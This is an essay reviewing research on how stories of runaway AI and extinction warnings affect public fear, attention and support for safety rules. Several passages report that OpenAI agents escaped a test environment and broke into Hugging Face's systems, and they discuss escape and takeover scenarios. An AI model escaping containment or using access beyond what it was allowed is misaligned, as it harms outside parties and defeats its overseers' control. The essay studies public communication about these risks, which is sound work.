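People who perceive little threat may ignore a warning, as many Americans did with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In 1988 American authorities urged 80 million households to test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but most people thought their own homes were safe and didn't test. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities neglected efficacy. They assured people that local reactors were safe, but in a French poll near two nuclear power stations, 40% wanted to know what would protect the public in an accident, while only 11% wanted information about the risk of one.

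Witte suggested that dread roughly corresponds to high threat and unfamiliarity to low efficacy, because people don't know what to do about a hazard they don't understand. A story of runaway AI combines dread and unfamiliarity, so her model predicts that many people who believe the story will try not to think about it. If the story proposes no response, readers rely on their existing beliefs about efficacy, and Pew found that most Americans have little faith in their government to regulate AI.

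Witte's model fits personal precautions better than political action, because sunscreen protects whoever wears it, while a letter to a senator protects nobody unless thousands of others write too. Witte also classes angry protest by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, alongside denial. Campaigners for AI safety would probably count such protest as a success, so a message could fail by her definition and still help to get a law passed.

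### How large the effects are

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The table gives the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour as d, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

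| Fear appeals tested | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

If half of an unexposed group would back a proposal, an effect of 0.29 would bring support to about 61% among those exposed. That gain would be useful to a campaign, but about 39% still would not back the proposal.

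These results count against the strongest reading of Witte's model. Messages without an efficacy statement were less effective but still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening made no difference on average. Only 21 samples tested this, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a writer gains little by changing a disaster that kills thousands into one that kills everyone.

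Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a bleaker conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended. In the six qualifying studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). This is a better test of Witte's model than the one by Tannenbaum and colleagues, who compared messages from different experiments that may have differed in other ways. But with only six studies, Peters and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect at low efficacy.

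Fear appeals can tell people that a recommended response works or that they are able to carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found an effect of 0.35 for messages stating that the response works and 0.18 for messages that didn't address this. Telling people they could carry out the response made no detectable difference. Only one of the experiments reviewed varied the two kinds of information separately, so the contrast needs further testing. If the contrast holds for AI, campaigners should spend more words on why a safety law would reduce the danger than on how easy it is to email a senator.

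These averages come mainly from health messages, and the average participant in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection was about 23 years old. Messages about the environment or society are closer to AI policy. Their effect was 0.24 in that collection but 0.06 in Bigsby and Albarracín's, which counted intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. An effect of 0.06 would move support from 50% to about 52%. Each effect was estimated from only about a dozen samples, but together they suggest that a frightening story about AI will change people's attitudes more than their behaviour.

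### Underestimating a curve

To find a runaway story plausible, readers also have to accept growth that most people misjudge. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to project a curve as if it were closer to a straight line. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year soon leaves the straight line through its first two points far behind:

| Year | Doubling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
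| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

When Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series in 1975, it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that this tendency to underestimate exponential growth affects even highly educated people who know about it. They argue that *AI 2027* therefore feels unrealistic to the public and is easy to dismiss.

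That is plausible, but the classic experiments don't establish it. Participants in those experiments extended a series themselves, whereas *AI 2027* gives its readers the multipliers. Those readers might still reject the result because their own guess would have been much lower.

Correcting the bias also wouldn't show whether AI will improve exponentially. In the relation dI/dt = I^a, a system whose intelligence I starts at 1 reaches about 22,000 at t = 10 if a is 1, but only 36 if a is 0.5. Extending the initial rate in a straight line gives 11 in both cases, which is too low by a factor of about 2,000 in the first and about 3 in the second. A reader who doubts the explosion may have misjudged the curve, or may have a reasonable view about recalcitrance, meaning how hard AI is to improve.

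### Distance and absorption

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman describe an event as psychologically distant when it is far off in time or place, happens to other people or seems unlikely. People think about distant events more abstractly. An intelligence explosion is distant in several of these ways for most readers, so the theory predicts that they will endorse a principle, such as safety before speed, without feeling any urgency about it.

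Some evidence suggests that people worry less about AI risks that seem more distant. DIZH, a digitalization programme run by Zurich's universities, summarizes experiments with over 10,000 people in the US and Britain, who were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss than about AI threatening humanity. But job loss is also more familiar and more probable than extinction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to distance.

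Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI. They attribute the rise partly to the self-reference effect, because any parent can imagine losing a child. But that effect is mainly a finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which doesn't mean they will campaign about it.

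A 1965 experiment by Powell, from Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, varied closeness more directly by presenting a threat to the listener, to the listener's family or to the nation. The threat to the family worked best (an effect of 0.84), followed by the threat to the nation (0.01) and the threat to the listener (−0.52). Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so the exact figures mean little, but the result is a reason not to assume that closer threats always work better.

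Stories can absorb readers and make a distant event feel present. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called this absorption "transportation" and measured it with a questionnaire after people had read a short story. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story and the fewer false notes they found in it. Some of the causation could run the other way, since a reader who spots a false note may stop being absorbed. But instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with the story.

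Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares present their Sable plot as fiction, but this research suggests it will shape beliefs anyway. It also suggests an absorbed reader of Urban's essay is less likely to notice that the argument about recalcitrance is missing.

Absorption in a story doesn't favor any particular policy, because readers adopt whatever lesson the plot carries. A reader absorbed in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* sees a response succeed, but someone who knows only the racing ending may conclude that responses fail, even though *AI 2027* was written in the hope of preventing that outcome.

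### Does talk of extinction repel people?

Trippenbach and colleagues want strong AI rules, but they think warning of extinction is a poor way to win support for them. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers a defence against thoughts of death. They draw on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by believing in a worldview that gives life meaning and by feeling that they live up to it. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly.

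In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a delay, everyone rates essays that praise or criticize their country. Those who wrote about death should judge the critic more harshly. In a 2010 meta-analysis, the average effect was about d = 0.8, far above the figure for fear appeals.

Large replications have not found the mortality salience effect, in which reminders of death make people defend their worldview more strongly. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, tested a classic version with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, with or without the original researchers' help. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most ways of reanalysing the data give evidence against the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023),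 in *Not so terrifying after all?*, pooled their own failed replications and found an average effect that did not differ significantly from zero. They could not rule out that recruiting online or changes in society had weakened the effect.

The theory's defenders can point to some positive results. *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues) found an average effect of 0.34 for combining reminders of death and of a social norm, but also signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished or that researchers had used flexible methods. *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife and colleagues, 2025) confirmed with 3,447 people that a reminder of death brings death-related thoughts to mind.

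That result supports only the first link in the theory. It also raised a problem, because thoughts of death came to mind more easily immediately than after a delay. Researchers had justified the delay in their experiments by assuming that people suppress such thoughts at first, as *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* explains.

Tannenbaum and colleagues offer a more practical test, since 89 of their samples received fear appeals that used the word "death". They checked three predictions from terror management theory and found support for none, though one comparison did differ in the direction the theory predicts. When a message asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning, the effect was −0.11 if the message mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. But the second figure comes from only six samples, and the confidence intervals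 overlap.

Trippenbach and colleagues also supply a counterexample to the terror management explanation. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing opinion and policy, and say it succeeded because people still remembered bombed cities. If so, reminding millions of viewers that they could die did not stop the film from working, and the obstacle for extinction messages is that the danger is unfamiliar. Such messages may still perform badly, as the group's own message test suggests, but terror management is a weak explanation for that.

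### One message, scored twice

The theories become easier to compare when they have a particular message to work on. Here is a short runaway story of a familiar kind:

> Soon AI will start improving itself. Within days it will be far smarter than any human. Nobody will be able to stop it, and everyone will die.

A campaigner could rewrite it around a recent event and a specific request:

> In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers during a test. Companies now use AI to help build more capable AI, and a future system could escape for good and kill billions of people. In a two-minute call, you can ask your senator to vote for outside security inspections before such tests begin. Inspectors could find the gaps that let agents out.

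The scores below run from 0 (absent) to 3 (explicit and specific). They are judgements about the wording, and real readers might react differently.

| Quality | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3: everyone dies | 3: billions could die |
| Likelihood | 3: certain, with no evidence | 2: possible, with a real incident as evidence |
| Efficacy | 0: no response can work | 3: a named measure, a reason it would help and an easy step |
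| Closeness | 1: "soon", but no place or people | 2: a recent event and the reader's own senator |

Witte's model predicts that the original will lead readers to avoid the subject and that the rewrite will lead them to act. The meta-analyses suggest a smaller difference, with the original perhaps having a weak positive effect and the rewrite a somewhat stronger one. Readers of the rewrite are also asked to make only one phone call, and appeals for one-time actions worked better than appeals for repeated ones. The rewrite may be less forceful because it makes the threat seem less likely, but it isn't honest to say that something "will" happen when nobody can forecast it.

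The action a story asks readers to support has to address the danger it describes. Requiring tests before release is popular in polls, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test. A writer who used the break-in to argue for such a law would raise readers' sense of efficacy by promising protection the law couldn't provide.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly on what happens when a story tells readers that "nobody will be able to stop it." Lack of control is part of dread, so Slovic's findings imply that the sentence will increase demand for strict rules. In Witte's model, it takes away readers' belief that anything can be done, so they should avoid the subject. Both could be right if readers tell a pollster that they want a law and then avoid the subject. An experiment could test this by adding the sentence to a story for a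 random half of participants, asking everyone about a specific law, and then offering them a chance to write to a legislator.

Explaining how recursive self-improvement works should make it more familiar and therefore, on Slovic's account, less alarming. But if people are calm because of exponential growth bias, a clear explanation of the curve should alarm them more. In Witte's model, a third possibility is that people who understand a hazard feel better able to act on it.

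The theories also predict different effects from mentioning extinction. Mentioning it should increase support if dread drives opinion, and reduce support if terror management theory is right. The fear-appeal experiments suggest that it makes little difference once a message is moderately frightening.

An earlier date has the same double effect. Superintelligence in 2028 is psychologically closer than superintelligence in 2060, so it should feel more urgent. But a reader who thinks Congress needs five years to pass a law may decide that only the later date leaves time to act.

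## Whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms

Many critics believe that talk of existential risk from AI draws concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost privacy. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

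### Who is supposed to be distracted

In a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", the journal *Nature* endorsed the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. In his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial's comparison of warnings of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors' two main complaints were that the doomsday story encourages nations to race each other and that it lets a small group of technology executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and regulation.

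Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), accuses the companies more directly. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that their leaders market AI as "superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable it is, while lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper in which she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to ideologies with roots in eugenics. But that is a claim about motives, which don't determine whether a warning is correct or whether it distracts people.

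Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, critics again complained that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real problems worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons.

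Critics who say extinction talk is a distraction have different audiences in mind. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of DAIR said that it distracts both the public and regulators. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blames reporters who invite such forecasts. A reader could lose interest in biased algorithms, a newspaper could drop a story about them, or a legislature could run out of time for a bill about them. Each could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

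### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned the critics' articles and interviews into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
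2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. For each alleged effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT's success explains the investment better than talk of existential risk does. They also argue that executives are prominent because they have money and power, and that industries such as tobacco have usually played down their dangers instead of advertising them.

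They also doubt that AI companies steer debate towards the future. They cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that restrictive agreements kept staff from warning regulators about safety risks. That evidence is weak, because a company can talk publicly about distant dangers while hiding specific ones in its own work. Gebru accuses the companies of doing much the same.

Their case is stronger on legislation. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. He thought the vetoed bill overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialized models.

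Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since interest in one danger of a technology can make people interested in its other dangers. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI.

The formal version is easier to refute than the critics' own claim. It requires all four effects, though any one of them might be enough to distract people. It also leaves out the simplest mechanism. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and his co-authors in Noema, argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. This could cause distraction even if no executive wanted it. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.

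### Three experiments on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards.

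Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P accounts for the number of hypotheses tested.

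| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
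| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people doubt that AI causes present harms, and in the first study they strengthened that belief. In the third study, which included every rating, people in all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

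One result does support the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, though this narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The larger third study didn't replicate this result. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points, and the published P-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.05, so a small reduction remains possible. Any such reduction might be a contrast effect, since losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

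The experiments also don't rule out slower kinds of distraction. Participants saw one set of headlines and answered once, whereas the critics worry about months of coverage in which topics compete for attention. The ratings also let people score every harm highly, and someone can be certain that AI discriminates against job applicants but never think about it. A test closer to the critics' concern would give people $100 to divide between charities that work on different AI risks, and repeat the offer after weeks of reading such coverage.

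Hoes described the result more carefully than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. As of late 2026, no other team seems to have repeated the experiments. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accepts them as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals, but treats whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

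Polls from 2026 also give little sign that talk of extinction has distracted the public. After Coxon's thread, Americans still rated protecting workers from AI about as highly as keeping AI under human control. Opposition to nearby data centres, one of Lennard's examples, had already grown by the summer.

### Space in the news

If talk of extinction distracted journalists from AI's present harms, it should take up a large share of their coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* analyzes 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative impacts of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them and societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, in 50.6%. Even if every article on existential risk had discussed a present harm instead, the number discussing present harms would have grown by only about 8%.

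Environmental damage was the only present harm in that study that received less coverage than extinction. It appeared in 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as mentioned extinction, but these figures don't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of environmental damage.

Differences between outlets offer a rough test of the distraction hypothesis. As it would predict, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%). But among American outlets, the right-leaning ones also reported more on discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%), according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Much of that coverage concerned alleged bias against conservatives, so political preference explains the pattern better than competition for space does.

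These counts treat a front-page story and a brief item as equal, and they end almost two years before Coxon's thread. His warning in September 2026 surely took airtime from other news, but not necessarily from news about AI's present harms. If Anderson Cooper had not interviewed him on CNN, the programme might have covered an election or a storm instead of faulty facial recognition.

### Legislators' time and funders' money

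The best evidence that officials were distracted is the emphasis on existential risk at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, notes that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 summit in Paris. It welcomed the shift because resources were limited, which is the same reason the critics give, but it also urged policymakers to understand the existential threat.

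President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came out at the height of that year's concern about extinction, but it also addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses, so one document could evidently cover both subjects. President Trump has since rescinded the order, including its protections against present harms, though this had more to do with a change of government than with distraction by talk of extinction.

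Funding records from that period don't show a collapse in support for work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it awarded DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. Its awards to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take a year or more to change direction, and these groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

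None of this measures how much time legislators or their staff spend on each subject. A researcher could count committee hearings, or compare how long bills on present harms took to reach a vote before and after each wave of warnings. Until someone does, the idea that talk of extinction distracts legislators is the least tested version of the claim, and probably the one with the largest consequences if true.

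### Price's argument and the best answer to it

Price thinks *Nature*'s editors ignored the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He shortens this rule to "big bang, low bar". Emergency rooms follow it when they accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He would treat that rate as the highest acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. A one in ten million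 chance of killing all eight billion people alive still amounts to 800 expected deaths.

Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe from past cases. He replies that safety engineers often have to work with experts' rough judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that the rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 8%.

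This is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis. Concern about extinction could be justified and still draw some attention away from present harms. Price argues that people should care about both, and that separate camps use limited time and money inefficiently.

Critics can reply that a priority has to be urgent as well as important. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* whether signatories of the extinction statement thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they wrote, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The executives kept building, perhaps because they thought the danger was some way off, or because they expected a rival to carry on without them. The critics'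 reply is also less convincing in 2026 than it was in 2023, because AI agents have since broken into another company's computers and now do part of the work of building their successors.

Price's rule sets a bar for taking a risk seriously but doesn't determine how much to spend on it. That depends on how much good additional spending would do. Suppose $1 million spent on testing medical AI would save 20 lives. If the same sum spent on preventing extinction would cut the chance of it by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average among people now alive, and medical testing would be the better use. If it would cut the chance by one in 100 million, it would save 80. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and counting future generations would make the case for work on extinction much stronger.

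Some rules can address both present harms and the risk of extinction. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would cover both a hospital's faulty diagnostic system and an AI agent that escaped from a test.

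## Whether the runaway story persuades people to back safety rules

Researchers have tested talks, articles, slogans and scripts about AI catastrophe on the public, and the results depend heavily on whether they measured concern, support for rules, or action. A story about runaway AI can frighten people without making them want a law, and people who want a law may never write to anyone about it. Campaigners who argue over whether such stories "work" often mean different things by the word.

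Most of these tests used short messages rather than complete stories such as *AI 2027*. The closest to a complete story was a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### An evening at Harvard

About 180 people came to the talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

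Respondents chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
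|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it shows very little. Attendees also decided for themselves whether they counted as experts.

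The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate before the talk was already about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker for an hour may lean towards the answer he would like, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker also co-wrote the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it.

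Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had known only a little about the subject (by 0.80 on a five-point scale). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their minds. They may be right, but nobody knows how fast AI will improve itself, so it isn't obviously good that beginners became more confident in their answers.

The event provides almost no evidence about support for safety rules. The closest question, which used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and someone can strongly agree with that and still oppose every AI bill in Congress. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

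### Alarming articles

Reading can also change people's views, though not always the ones you would expect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a packet they called "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. After reading it, 97 people passed a comprehension test.

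The researchers used Bayes factors to judge the changes. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the packet had an effect as if it had none. The factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 37 for reduced confidence in AI safety testing. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the runaway story.

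The loss of confidence in testing should worry anyone who hopes fear will produce support for testing laws, because readers who think AI is dangerous and that tests can't make it safe have less reason to ask for tests. But the loss may not be real. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and every participant got them in the same order. If the later questions invited more doubt, measured confidence would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The same problem could have hidden a real change in beliefs about losing control. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is much more reliable.

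The main part of the experiment had 718 other participants, who read neutral explanations of AI. Half the versions described AI in human terms, as systems that "think" and "make decisions", and half described the same systems mechanically. The wording made no substantial difference to readers' opinions. For 12 of 13 outcomes the data favoured no effect, and the other was unclear. Hou and colleagues found that, at least over a single sitting, a text's claims matter more than whether it makes the machine sound like a person, although critics often blame human-like language for the public's fears about AI.

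Counterarguments also change how people respond to a warning. Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, tested arguments on the American public in what they called "a casual little survey". About 570 people took part, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Without counterarguments, their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3%. When counterarguments appeared next to the arguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. The size of the change also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons.

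This small, easily reversed effect looks very different from the result at Harvard. An hour with a practised speaker should have a larger effect than a paragraph on a screen, and the Harvard audience wanted to be there. In an election campaign, however, most voters would encounter the argument as Grace and Young's participants did, briefly and with somebody disputing it.

### Support for rules moves less than worry

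In May 2024, researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. One group read a mock news article about the dangers of AI, another read one about its benefits, and a control group read neither. The article about dangers covered mistakes, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write, but it did not tell a runaway story. The researchers measured opinions about AI and about regulation on the same seven-point scale.

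| Opinion | Effect of the gloomy article | Effect of the cheerful article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, education and so on | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | +0.21 | No significant change |

The gloomy article changed opinions about AI three or four times as much as it changed support for regulation. The cheerful article made people like AI more but didn't make them want fewer rules. This is mildly good news for supporters of regulation, since they can expect many cheerful articles about AI.

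The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule removed impatient people only from the other groups. If impatient people care less about regulation, some of the 0.21 difference comes from removing them.

In a 2021 experiment, some participants read a single sentence warning that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message. A brief mention of extinction evidently has little effect on such support.

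Support for rules moves so little partly because it has little room to grow. Large majorities already backed oversight in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and the remaining people may have firm reasons for saying no.

The tone of a message also seems to affect concern and support differently. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk. Fearful messages raised people's sense of danger most, while hopeful ones increased support for regulation most, partly by strengthening the belief that regulation would work, which fits the research on efficacy. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for one policy, a six-month pause in AI development. This makes sense because scared people might want a pause if they see no better option, whereas a testing regime appeals only to people who think tests can help.

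Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot with 100 participants in which short explanations raised concern about AI and support for regulating it. The pilot is small enough to need repeating regardless of who ran it, and its author believes that building a mass movement is essential to AI safety.

Two other experiments, with 39 and 40 participants, found no significant effect on attitudes to international cooperation on AI. In one, people thought through whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. In the other, they played a US president facing a crisis after a Chinese breakthrough. But these experiments could easily have missed a useful effect. With about 20 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only effects of around 0.9 standard deviations or more, three times the average for fear appeals. Most participants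 also favoured cooperation already. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged above 6 for the statement that no single country should control superintelligent AI.

### From executives' warnings to a real break-in

The research firm Engagious tested arguments closer to the ones campaigners use. In July and August 2026, it ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script about AI while turning a dial to show how they felt about each part. The results are in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

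The script started with present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, then turned to catastrophe and ended with six measures:

- federal tests of AI systems for dangerous abilities
- a duty on AI companies to report incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

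In the July round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners for incident reporting don't have to persuade people that AI could end the world. The result is less surprising for some measures than for others, since someone might want a say over a data centre because of its noise, for example. Participants had also just heard a list of present harms, which gave them other reasons to agree.

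The catastrophe part of the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The 2023 extinction statement may also fail to persuade conservatives, since its most famous signatories ran AI companies.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect, with participants who would have considered the danger speculative in July now finding it plausible. Conservatives grudgingly came to accept regulation.

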